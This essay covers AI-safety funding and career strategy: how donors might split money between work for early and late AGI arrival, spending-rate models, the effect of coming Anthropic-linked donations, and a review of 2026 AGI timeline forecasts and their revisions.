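A person choosing a career is like a very small donor, adding one working life to a field of hundreds or thousands of people. In 2023 Ryan Kidd gave advice for this case in *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*. "Argmax" is the mathematical name for the option that scores highest, and AGI means roughly human-level AI. Kidd had noticed newcomers to AI safety abandoning their other plans for research that would be useful only if AGI came soon, often without the experience to contribute much to it.

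Kidd suggests that a newcomer start by estimating the probability of AGI arriving in 2027, 2032 and 2042. The newcomer then writes down the best plan for each date, as if that date were certain, and estimates how much each plan would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Finally, they multiply each plan's reduction in risk by the probability of its date and work towards the plan with the highest result.

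Suppose a student gives the three dates probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%. The student expects to achieve 1 unit of impact by starting work at once for 2027, 2 units by training briefly for 2032, and 4 units by taking a doctorate to prepare for 2042. Multiplying each probability by its impact gives scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.6, so the student should take the doctorate.

Kidd spent a few hours thinking about the method and half an hour writing the post, and did not intend people to follow it mechanically. The "~" in the title means "approximately" and allows for blending plans. Someone who is risk-averse or wants to achieve something even if AGI comes in 2027 can choose a plan that helps across several possible arrival dates. Kidd also warns readers against adjusting the probabilities to justify a plan they already like, and asks them to consider what would happen to the field if everyone used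 the method.

Several commenters thought that newcomers would underestimate their impact at the early dates. One noted that some people had made useful contributions within a year, though most of them already had a background in machine learning. Another thought that people who choose research tend to overlook what they could do on a short timeline through governance or outreach. With a higher impact estimate for 2027, the same method could favor starting work immediately.

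Newcomers may also forget how many other people will join the field. One commenter noted that a researcher is more useful in a field of 300 than in a field of 1,500. Suppose the student's estimates ignored this, and the field will have 300 researchers in 2027, 600 in 2032 and 1,500 in 2042. Under logarithmic returns, the student should divide the impact estimate for 2032 by 2 and the one for 2042 by 5. The scores are then nearly equal, at 0.3, 0.3 and 0.32.

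Close results like this are hard to act on. A commenter imagined someone whose impact would be 8 times greater on a long timeline but who thought a short timeline 7 times more likely. The method favours the long timeline by about 14%, but this person would spend years preparing for a world they did not expect to see. The commenter thought the mental strain could outweigh the small advantage.

Another reply criticised the method for treating the estimates as fixed. A person who plans as though 2042 were certain has no reason to look for evidence about the date, or about how useful they would be if AGI came sooner, so their estimates may be no better when they review the plan. A commenter suggested planning in stages, with one strategy up to 2027 and a revised one if AGI has not arrived by then. The commenter also recommended trying some research before committing to a doctorate, because people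 who have never done any don't know whether they would be good at it.

If every newcomer followed the advice and took a doctorate, the field would produce less research in the next few years, and the early scenario would become more neglected. Like each of the 100 donors in the example, a newcomer therefore needs to estimate what the others will do as well as when AGI will arrive.

### Work useful on both timelines

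A grant can work like one of Kidd's blended plans. Suppose a specialised short-timeline project achieves its full effect if AI arrives early and nothing if it arrives late, while a specialised long-timeline project does the reverse. If the probability of early arrival is 0.4 and of late arrival 0.6, and full effect counts as 1, the two projects have expected effects of 0.4 and 0.6. A general project that is 70% as effective as the better specialised project in each case has an expected effect of 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.7, which is higher than either specialised project's.

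Other people's spending narrows the general project's lead. With $300 million already on the short side and $900 million on the long side, a short-side dollar does twice as much expected good as a long-side dollar. If a long-side dollar is worth 1, the general project is worth 0.7 × (2 + 1) = 2.1, and the short-timeline specialist is worth 2. The general project is still the best choice, but by only 5%.

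General work is especially useful to a small donor who is unsure of the probabilities. With the same spending by others, a project that is 70% effective on both timelines is the best choice whenever the chance of early arrival is between about 13% and 44%. For the $10 million donor who can't decide between 20% and 40%, such a project is the best choice at either figure and avoids a choice between opposite extremes.

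A large donor should be even more willing to fund general work. Once the donor has funded both sides to the point where the next dollar does the same expected good on either, a general project needs to be only a little more than 50% as effective as the specialized projects in each scenario to be the better choice.

A weak compromise can still be worse than either specialist. A project that is 45% effective on both timelines scores 0.45 in the simple comparison, below the long-timeline specialist's 0.6, and it also fails the 50% test once the sides are level. In that case, it is better to follow Cotton-Barratt's advice and run separate efforts for early and late AI. Some valuable work is also hard to make useful on both timelines. MacAskill and Taylor think detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are most useful if AI arrives soon, while building a strong AI safety community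 in China probably takes a long time and matters more if AI arrives late.

Coefficient Giving uses both approaches. One of its teams plans for the possibility that transformative AI arrives within the next few years, while the others cover particular subjects and hedge across possible arrival dates.

### Money that has not arrived yet

The totals in the gap-filling rule include money that donors have not given yet. Money that arrives after the early deadline can help only if AI comes late, so it counts toward the long-timeline total even if its donors have made no decision about timelines.

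Anthropic's share sale is a current example. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) valued the company's charitable fund, employees' pledged shares and the company's matching gifts at about $144 billion in total on 23 November 2026. Most holders may have to wait up to 180 days before they can sell, and the founders up to 365. The fund has no timetable for paying out money, and the founders' pledges, which come on top of the $144 billion, are not legally binding. Once the shares can be sold, spending the proceeds well still takes time. Kumar Garg, whose organisation matches funders with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that putting philanthropic money to use is hard and not automatic.

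Only part of this money will go to AI safety, but even a small part could change a donor's split. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* cites an estimate that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year. One per cent of the lower figure would add up to $2 billion in about five and a half years.

Suppose that $2 billion goes to AI safety after the early deadline, bringing others' spending on long-timeline work from $900 million to $2.9 billion. At a 40% chance of early arrival, the $1 billion donor should then give everything to short-timeline work, instead of $580 million to short-timeline work and $420 million to long-timeline work. At a 20% chance, the $200 million donor should switch from giving everything to long-timeline work to giving everything to short-timeline work.

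The later money may not arrive, and the donor should weigh both outcomes rather than plan on the average. If the $2 billion has a 50% chance of arriving, the right split is about 790/210, because a dollar for long-timeline work would be worth much more if the $2 billion didn't come. Planning on the average of $1 billion would give a split of about 980/20.

Jeff Kaufman uses similar arithmetic for individual charities in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025). If other people will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, an extra $100,000 would be about 9% of this year's budget but only about 1% of next year's.

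A donor's future income also affects how to split the budget. Suppose a foundation spends $100 million a year on problems that nobody else funds, and AI is equally likely to arrive in 10 years or in 20. If the foundation split each year's money evenly, the early problem would get $500 million by its deadline. If AI had not arrived by then, the late problem would get $500 million from the first decade and $1 billion from the second. To give each problem $1 billion, the foundation has to spend everything on the early problem for the first 10 years.

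This reasoning applies only where later money can do the same job. Serial work needs an early start, so a donor should consider it separately and count only the money that will reach it in time, which may be very little. Later donors may also avoid some causes altogether. *we need unhobbled donors* predicts that the OpenAI Foundation will avoid work that affects OpenAI's position, so its billions should not count towards the total for such work, however late AI arrives.

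## Splitting the money compared with waiting

The gap-filling rule assumes that the donor spends everything now, based on the best available guess about the date. Waiting is better only if the donor learns enough in the meantime to outweigh the disadvantages of the delay.

### A one-year example

Suppose an early arrival has a 40% chance and a late one 60%. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that nobody else funds either side, and that the good done rises with the square root of the money, so four times the money does twice as much good. Spending the whole budget on the right side today counts as 1. If the donor puts a share x into short-timeline work and the rest into long-timeline work, the expected score is

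0.4 × √x + 0.6 × √(1 − x)

The best x is about 31%, which scores 0.72.

Now suppose the donor waits a year and then learns for certain whether AI will come early or late. By then, short-timeline work can no longer help, while long-timeline work keeps 95% of its value. The donor scores 0 if AI comes early and 0.95 if it comes late, for an expected score of 0.57.

| Plan | Score if AI comes early | Score if AI comes late | Expected score |
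|---|---|---|---|
| Split now, 31% short and 69% long | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Spend everything on long-timeline work now | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Wait a year, then spend everything on the right side | 0 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Short-timeline work now, long-timeline work in a year | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

Waiting a year does worse even than putting the whole budget into long-timeline work now. A donor who waits and then learns that AI is coming early can no longer do anything about it, so waiting amounts to funding only long-timeline work a year later.

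Waiting becomes better than splitting the money if more than about 38% of the short-timeline value survives the delay. That threshold is fairly stable under other assumptions. If returns are logarithmic and other people spend $300 million on short-timeline work and $900 million on long-timeline work, the threshold is 44% for a donor with $200 million and 40% for a donor with $1 billion.

How much of a grant's value survives a one-year delay depends on how far away the early date is. Suppose a team of model testers needs a year to hire its staff. If AI arrives in two years, a grant made today buys one year of testing, and a grant made next year buys none. If AI arrives in three years, a grant made today buys two years of testing and a grant made next year buys one, so half the value survives. In that case, waiting scores 0.77, which is higher than the score for splitting.

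To get that score, however, the donor must know two years ahead that AI is coming. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that the date will probably stay unclear until events arrive. Suppose the year of waiting brings only a signal that is right 80% of the time, and the donor then splits the money according to the signal. If half the short-timeline value survives, the score is 0.65. The signal has to be right about 93% of the time to match the 0.72 from splitting today. If the year brings no information, waiting scores 0.60. Waiting loses little value only while the early date is still years away, which is when the date is hardest to know.

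### Short-timeline work first

A donor can also hold back only part of the money. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, notes that moving from short-timeline to long-timeline work is easier than the reverse, because if advanced AI arrives late, there is time to make a new plan. This is one of several reasons Delaney gives for leaning towards earlier dates, perhaps by focusing on the 30th percentile of one's timelines. Taken further, this reasoning implies doing short-timeline work now and long-timeline work later, if advanced AI has not arrived by then.

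In the example, the best version of this plan spends a third of the budget now and saves the rest. It scores 0.70, a little less than splitting everything today. If AI arrives early, the saved money is wasted, just as it would have been if spent on long-timeline work, unless it can still do some good afterwards. The donor therefore gains nothing by waiting in the early scenario and loses 5% of the value of long-timeline work in the late one.

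Investment returns could make up for the loss. Under square-root returns, offsetting a 5% loss of value takes about 11% more money, so the savings must grow by about 11% for each year of waiting. Shares in large American companies have historically returned about 8.5% a year. At that rate, the plan comes within 1% of splitting everything today, so a donor could reasonably choose either for work that loses only 5% of its value in a year.

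Serial work loses more value when it is deferred. If a year's delay reduces its value by 10%, savings have to grow 23% to compensate, and if the reduction is 20%, they have to grow 56%. Delaney exempts community-building from the argument for flexibility because nobody can rush it at the end. A donor drawn to the deferral argument could still fund new institutes and doctoral places now, alongside the short-timeline work, and save only the money for research that somebody could do just as well in 2032.

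### How fast to spend

A foundation has to plan for more than one year, and its main choice is what fraction of its money to spend each year. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents the most detailed model of that choice. In the model, a single funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well, for example by not causing an existential catastrophe.

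The funder has a stock of money, which grows with investment returns and shrinks with spending. Spending adds to two other stocks, research and influence. Research includes technical knowledge, skilled safety researchers and safe models that the funder's side controls. Influence is the degree of control over how AGI is developed, through personal connections or laws.

Research spending and influence spending both have diminishing returns within each year. In Cook's estimates, doubling a year's research spending produces 1.23 times as much new research, and doubling influence spending produces 1.15 times as much new influence. A funder who skips a year therefore can't fully catch up by spending twice as much in the next. Research goes out of date at about 3% a year, while influence halves in under three years and becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it.

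Together, research and influence make up the funder's preparedness, P. If AGI arrives in a given year, the chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^(−k(P − P₀)))

where P₀ is the preparedness that gives a 50% chance and k sets how steeply the chance rises. On a graph this is an S-shaped curve, flat at first, steep in the middle and flat again at the top. The model multiplies the chance of success in each year by the probability that AGI arrives in that year, adds up the results, and searches for the spending schedule with the highest total. It can also include a warning signal that releases saved funds shortly before AGI arrives.

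Under the logarithmic rule in Cotton-Barratt's models, the first dollars always do the most good, but on an S-shaped curve they may do almost none, because a poorly prepared funder is still on the flat part. When Cook and Corlouer gave the funder a tenth of the original budget, saving became more attractive, since the funder could reach the steep part only later. With ten times the original budget, it was better to spend much faster and reach the steep part at once.

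The table gives approximate average spending rates from 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's money each year.

| Chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| 10% (medium) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| 4% (hard) | 35% | 8% | 5% to 6.5% |

At the time, funders concerned with AI risk were spending at most about 3% of their money a year. Ignoring investment returns, a foundation that spends 5% of its remaining money each year has spent 23% of its original funds after five years. At 12% a year it has spent 47%, and at 35% it has spent 88%.

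A donor in 2026 should read the columns as years from the time of writing rather than as calendar dates. A median of 2030 was eight years away when Cook and Corlouer wrote, so it corresponds to about 2034 today. Ord's median for transformative AI, 2038, is 12 years away and falls between the first two columns, though Ord's threshold is not quite the same as theirs.

### Wagers on early and late dates

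The model splits spending between research and influence, and in most runs each received roughly half. This doesn't give a split between short-timeline and long-timeline work, because research can mean testing current models or training students, and influence can mean a lobbying campaign this year or a long career in government. A donor can use the model to decide how fast to spend, but needs another method to divide the money between early and late scenarios.

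A funder who expects AGI soon might still save for a late arrival because they think nothing can be done in time for an early one. Cook and Corlouer found that this is only occasionally the right choice. The chance of success has to be very low now but able to rise steeply after a few decades of preparation, other catastrophes have to be unlikely in the meantime, and influence has to either stay affordable or matter little. In their example, the median arrival date for AGI was 2030, and success would have had only a 0.1% chance if AGI had arrived in 2022, the year they wrote.

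The opposite bet is to spend quickly even though AGI will probably come late. This makes sense if research is a poor substitute for influence, and influence is quickly becoming more expensive or fading. One example of this case uses a median AGI arrival date of 2050. A donor who thinks governments and AI companies will soon stop listening to outsiders might accept this argument for near-term policy work even without expecting AGI soon.

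### How far to trust the rates

The model has about 40 inputs. Cook estimated each one after thinking about it for at least five minutes, and sometimes no longer. The starting sum was $4 billion, about an eighth of the wealth then linked to effective altruism. More than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed the following month. In one run, halving the starting sum lowered the model's overall score for success from 0.32 to 0.22.

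Cook assumed that the funder's money would grow 20% a year at first, with growth slowing to 8.5% over about a decade. Assuming slower growth lowered the best spending rate, but it was still higher than the rate at which funders were spending.

Cook later let nearly all the inputs vary at random and looked for a spending rate that did well across the results. The best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. Cook ran few samples and called the results preliminary, but these rates are far below the 25% to 35% in the first column of the table. A funder should spend at the higher rates only if it is confident that AGI is near.

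Several of the model's assumptions could change the answer in either direction. The model omits research that other people pay for, which Cook and Corlouer considered its biggest weakness, especially for long timelines. It also assumes that spending can't delay AGI, so it leaves out the main benefit of a law that slows development. Some readers objected to the assumption that there is always another project slightly worse than the last. If funders have already paid for everything worthwhile, spending several times as much could do harm, for example by giving the field a reputation for waste. A reviewer who had studied the same problem thought the model had errors large enough to make its exact numbers unreliable. The reviewer also noted that a donor who controls only part of the money has to predict how other donors will respond, which a model with one funder doesn't include.

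### Money left over after AI arrives

Michael Dickens, who writes about effective giving, had earlier built a simpler model with a more cautious answer. In the model, donors decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive or how much research is needed to make it safe. If the research is insufficient when AGI arrives, everyone dies, but if it is sufficient, donors can spend their remaining money on other good things.

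With a median arrival around 2050, the best spending rate peaks at 3% a year. With a median 100 years away, donors spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. Even with a median only ten years away, they spend 5% a year for the first decade and 1% to 2% a year after that. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a funder with a median eight years away spends 25% to 35% a year.

Much of the difference comes from the value of leftover money. Dickens counts it as a benefit, so donors have to weigh spending on safety against saving money to spend after AGI. Cook and Corlouer count only the chance of success, so their funder gains nothing from leftover money. An earlier version of Dickens's model also ignored leftover money, and it produced much higher spending rates, sometimes 100% of the budget. Dickens also assumes that donors can turn any amount of money into research instantly, so a late burst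 of spending works as well as years of steady funding. Waiting therefore does less harm than it does in Cook and Corlouer's model.

Dickens also applied the model to labour, treating recruitment as an investment that grows 20% a year. If the field starts with 1% of the people it needs and the median arrival date for AGI is 2050, everyone should recruit until 2050 and only then begin research. They would do no research in the half of cases where AGI arrives earlier, because such a small field would have little chance of success in those cases anyway. This is an extreme version of Ord's 2014 advice to build capacity first.

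A donor whose money is only for AI safety is closer to Cook and Corlouer's funder, while one who would happily spend it on something else after AGI is closer to Dickens's. People also disagree about how useful money will be after AGI. In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, ScienceMon (2025) asked whether to give faster to global health charities because superintelligence might be near. Tristan Cook replied that money probably won't be useful afterwards, since human extinction or loss of control is the most likely outcome and even good outcomes may look nothing like today's economy. Caleb Maresca disagreed, arguing that if AI replaces most human labour, people without savings may need help just when those with capital are earning high returns.

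Doing short-timeline work first would match splitting the whole budget now if the saved money could still do a little good after an early arrival. In the one-year example, the saved two-thirds of the budget would have to do only about 6% as much good as the whole budget would have done in short-timeline work today.

### The case for a large reserve

The most ambitious case for saving comes from Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a conversation between MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson. They discuss the possibility that AI investments will grow 10 to 100 times. They also question whether donors need to spend their money before AGI arrives. During an intelligence explosion, donors could hire millions of AI workers without the slow recruitment that limits organisations today. Donors who moved quickly might also find bargains before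 large institutions adapted.

If a donor's savings grew tenfold within the year, waiting in the one-year example would score 1.8 instead of 0.57. But that calculation leaves out the growth in other donors' money. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, an August 2026 reply from a charitable funding platform, points out that the donors who are about to start giving already own AI shares. Suppose a donor could give $1 billion this year and provide half of all philanthropic funding. If AI shares grow tenfold, the donor will have $10 billion, but the other donors' $100 billion a year will have become $1 trillion, so the donor's share will have fallen from half to about 1%.

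MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund recommends 30% to 50%. Ignoring investment returns, MacAskill's figure equals about 1.5% of the remaining money a year, which is lower than Dickens's rate for a median timeline of ten years. Manifund's equals 10% to 18% a year, which is within the range of Cook and Corlouer's original table.

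This disagreement is partly about what the money is for. In the EA Forum discussion of *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, one commenter explained that MacAskill sees some futures in which humanity survives as far better than others. A donor who cares most about reaching the best of these futures can wait until it is clearer how to do so, but one who mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe can't, because it may happen first. In the same discussion, Mowshowitz dismissed saving for this purpose, arguing that by the time the donor spends the money, either people will already have lost or funding will be abundant.

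### New donors and calendar time

The case for giving early has become more urgent because Anthropic's staff are expected to donate large sums. Jeff Kaufman made this case in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* in December 2025, when the company was reportedly considering a public share sale. Kaufman, who normally gives away half his income, was thinking of using some of his savings to give more. He wished he had supported the careers charity 80,000 Hours more before its largest funder arrived, and this time he could anticipate the new donations.

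In Kaufman's example, he has $200,000 to give to a charity whose other income rises from $1 million this year to $10 million next year. He can give it all now or half in each year. With logarithmic returns, the $100,000 he could hold back does nearly nine times as much good this year as next, and with square-root returns it does about three times as much. For waiting to do as much good in either case, the money would have to grow enormously in one year of investment.

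Two of Kaufman's reasons for doubt still apply. Anthropic might fail, or its staff might prefer other causes. Large funders may also weaken a small donor's case for giving early, because they can expect the same money and make their own grants sooner. If they do this until a dollar achieves as much this year as next, an individual gains nothing by giving early.

Organisations would need early money even if funding stayed level, because they take time to grow. Manifund argues that new groups need years to work out what to do, build trust among their staff and become credible to outsiders, and that a bigger grant later can't replace those years. Donors also need practice, because they learn which grants work only after making some. MacAskill partly agrees. He thinks it will often look best to spend now on being able to give more effectively later, and he worries that philanthropy may depend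 on real-world learning that AI labour can't speed up.

*we need unhobbled donors* warns that the debates of 2026 will shape what candidates campaign on in 2028, and that money arriving after those debates will have much less effect on policy. The post adds that recruits need time to get oriented, and that policy organisations may need years to earn officials' trust. A commenter on *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* expected attention, rather than money, to become the scarce resource, especially for important projects whose value is hard to judge. The commenter agreed that people would know more later, but thought they would have much less time to start anything.

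There may also be too few grantmakers to give the money away. *Philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately* describes them as a severe bottleneck in AI safety and quotes an estimate that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. A donor could therefore help a great deal by paying to train grantmakers before the new money arrives.

*How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff* reports that many incoming donors want to give now to projects that could use two or three times as much money next year. If a field-building group can double its budget each year without losing quality, and it starts with $2 million in 2027, it can use $16 million in 2030. If it starts with $2 million in 2029 instead, it can use only $4 million in 2030, however much its donors have saved.

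## What forecasts say about the date

The gap-filling rule needs a probability of early arrival, and the examples have assumed 20% or 40%. Published forecasts could justify either figure, and others well outside that range. The forecasts differ partly because people disagree and partly because they are forecasting different events.

### Two distributions from March 2026

In a March 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord compared his own distribution with that of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within a year. Kokotajlo forecasts when AI will be able to match or beat the best human experts at almost any mental task. His most likely single year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest 10% and latest 10% of possibilities,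 ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

Ord forecast when transformative AI would arrive. By his definition, such AI could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His median was 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He put the chance of arrival within five years at about one in five.

Ord also divided Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term. It gives a 28% chance of arrival during the current term, which ends in January 2029, 35% during the next term, 13% during the one after, and 24% later than that. A donor who funds lobbying can use these figures almost directly, because contacts in one administration may be worth little in the next. Planning only for the most likely term would leave the donor unprepared in 65% of cases.

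The median alone does not show how widely a forecast is spread. Ord thinks almost everyone who hears "four years" takes it to mean three to five, but Kokotajlo saw a 10% chance of arrival within one year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25.

### Revisions during 2026

Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, has revised its forecasts several times since. In April, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder, the threshold for fully automated programming, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI had been improving at programming faster than they expected, and coding agents had become a large business within months. By August, Kokotajlo's median for expert-level AI was November 2028, according to a reader who quoted his figures on the group's site.

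The group revised its forecasts again on 10 November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest in the group, had previously given a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029.

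Other people also moved their forecasts earlier. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher raised their estimate of the probability that AI research and development will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) moved his dates about a year earlier.

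| Forecaster | Event | Made in | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Transformative AI | March 2026, unchanged in July | Median 2038 |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site | AGI | September 2026 | Median February 2033 |
| Kokotajlo | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | August 2026 | Median November 2028, with 23% by the end of 2027 |
| Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | August 2026 | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
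| Wiblin | Fully automated AI research and development | July 2026 | Imaginable in 2027, plausible in 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 | Probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

The forecasts in the first and last rows could both be right. Ord told Wiblin in July that a newly trained, extraordinarily intelligent system might resemble a brilliant graduate, able to learn any job but inexperienced. He guessed that reaching senior-level performance could take six months to 20 years, depending on the job. A donor funding scholarships therefore needs the earlier date, while one funding work on a deployment law needs the later date.

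The last row also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if AI were developed as fast as technically feasible. A donor needs a probability of arrival that takes a possible slowdown into account. For example, if the chance of arrival by a certain date is 60% without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, the donor's estimate would be 45% (75% of 60%).

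### Broad or narrow

Ord begins the case for a broad distribution by pointing out that well-informed people disagree. Someone who gives a narrow range of dates has to assume that peers who disagree are very unlikely to be right, but in a dispute between equals the other side is right about half the time. The people who disagree also come from different fields, and nobody is well placed to judge all their evidence.

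Ord's second argument is that the experts' own distributions are broad. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a great deal, and Ord thinks averaging the three would be a reasonable choice for a donor. Since 2023, Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later and Erdil's has moved earlier.

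A donor can also average the two distributions from March. Kokotajlo gave about a 28% chance of arrival by early 2029 and Ord gave 10%, so weighting them equally gives 19%. That is slightly too high for transformative AI, because AI will probably reach Kokotajlo's threshold before it becomes transformative.

The main objection is that the evidence has improved since March. In August the AI Futures Project estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive by extrapolating three trends: the length of coding tasks AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and the leading AI company's revenue. All three gave similar dates, which made the group somewhat more confident. Kokotajlo noted that he had guessed the inputs without calculating what dates they would produce.

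This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent studies would be. The same few people chose the inputs for every method, and they acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. Revenue can also rise for reasons unrelated to the AI's capability. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and cut its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. He kept a 20% chance that it would arrive after January 2035.

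Wiblin gives several reasons why the wait could still be long. Nobody knows how many skills AI needs before it can improve itself without human help, or whether current training methods can produce all of them. Companies train AI most effectively on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as coding, and it is unclear how much this helps with messier work. In mid-2026, an AI running a café in Stockholm had spent most of its starting money within two months. Wiblin also expects growth in computing power to slow around 2030, when AI will be using a huge share of the world's chips.

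Recent progress is a good reason to assign more probability to the next few years. It is weaker evidence against the 2040s, because most of the uncertainty is about what happens after AI has mastered coding. The evidence can therefore justify an earlier median date while the range of plausible dates stays wide.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Much of the November revision depends on how fast AI is now improving. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration.

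Earlier evidence came mostly from coding. Anthropic reported in mid-2026 that Claude wrote 80% of the company's merged code and that each employee was shipping eight times as much code as 18 months before. In an April survey, the company's staff estimated on average that AI made them four times as fast. A METR study had found a speed-up of only 4% to 20%, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo settled on a twofold speed-up for coding.

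Faster coding does not speed up research by the same amount, since researchers must also choose what to try. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos, its strongest model at the time, on that choice. Other AI models judged Mythos's suggested direction better than the researchers' own in 64% of cases where the researchers believed they had taken a wrong turn, and in 20% of cases where they thought they had chosen well.

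Wiblin also checked whether the models themselves were improving faster. Mythos showed about six months' worth of improvement after only three months. Over the next two months, progress returned to its old rate, even though Anthropic's staff were using Mythos heavily in their research. Wiblin thought the jump probably came from training a much larger model, but warned that two data points were too few to be sure.

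METR's estimate is more relevant to a donor than the coding figures because it covers progress as a whole. Suppose that at the historical pace, transformative AI is 12 years away, arriving at the end of 2038. At a constant 1.3 times that pace, it would arrive in early 2036, at twice the pace at the end of 2032, and at three times the pace at the end of 2030. METR's uncertainty about the present speed therefore leaves a range of about five years for the arrival date, even if every company moves as fast as Anthropic.

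The date would be earlier still if each improvement in AI helped it make the next one sooner. Wiblin thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could prevent this. He notes that Anthropic's research staff has grown from tens to thousands without radically speeding up its progress.

Ord finds it credible that AI improving itself could cause an intelligence explosion, but he thinks it probably won't. He thinks this depends largely on whether progress comes from many small adjustments, which current models may be able to make, or from rare creative ideas. In July he said he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months. Both men expressed their doubts four months before the November revision, so neither took METR's estimate into account.

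### The forecasting record

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most people underestimated AI progress over the past 18 months. The general public underestimated it the most, along with superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events. AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but their predictions would have done well if readers had taken "six months" to mean six to 18 months.

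In March 2025 Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many people accused him of believing the AI companies' hype. Yet his estimates of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 were also too low. According to Wiblin, AI companies' revenue grew faster than almost anyone had expected.

Forecasts made for 2025 alone were more accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also close on most of the other tests, but they underestimated progress on Cybench by 20 percentage points.

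At least one prominent forecast predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and later raised the figure to about 75%. By November, however, the group thought the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

All these results concern test scores, revenue and other measures over a year or two. Nobody has a track record of predicting when transformative AI will arrive, which can happen only once. A donor has good reason to distrust a forecast that relied on slow progress in 2026, but has no similar evidence about who is right on the chance that transformative AI arrives after 2040.

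### How far a new date should move the money

Suppose a donor with $1 billion defines "early" as the next five years. As in the earlier examples, other people are spending $300 million on short-timeline work and $900 million on long-timeline work. The donor uses a distribution shaped like Ord's, with a 10% chance of arrival in the first quarter of the time to the median. The distribution stretches or shrinks in proportion to the median.

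| Median arrival | Chance of arrival within five years | Donor's short-timeline spending | Donor's long-timeline spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years away | 21% | $160 million | $840 million |
| 11 years away | 23% | $210 million | $790 million |
| 8 years away | 33% | $430 million | $570 million |
| 6 years away | 43% | $650 million | $350 million |
| 5 years away | 50% | $800 million | $200 million |

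Moving the median from 12 years to 11 shifts about 5% of the budget. Moving it from six years to five shifts about 15%, because more of the probability moves to within five years. A one-year revision therefore calls for only a small adjustment from a donor who shares Ord's view, but a larger one from a donor who already expects AI within several years.

The best split changes more sharply for a donor with $10 million. The whole gift should go to long-timeline work if the median forecast date is 11 years away, but to short-timeline work if it is ten years away. A wrong choice near the switching point loses little, because a dollar does almost the same good in either kind of work.

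Forecasts supply only the probabilities in this calculation. They don't show whether another $10 million would produce a useful law or a good research institute, or how much either would reduce the risk. Judgements about those questions can matter as much as the date. In the earlier example with a 40% chance of early arrival, the donor moved $377 million to short-timeline work after deciding that success was worth twice as much if AI came early. A change in the date alone would justify the same move only if the median fell from about six and a half years away to about four. The forecasts do give a reason to discount slow projects, since AI may arrive before they produce results.

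### Why the next shift may not be earlier

A good forecast already includes everything the forecaster expects to learn, so a donor shouldn't move the date another year earlier just because forecasts moved earlier over the past year. Suppose the chance of early arrival is 40% today, and next year's evidence will change it to either 60% or 20%. For 40% to be right, those two outcomes must be equally likely. If the donor thinks 60% is more likely, today's figure is too low, and the donor should raise it now.

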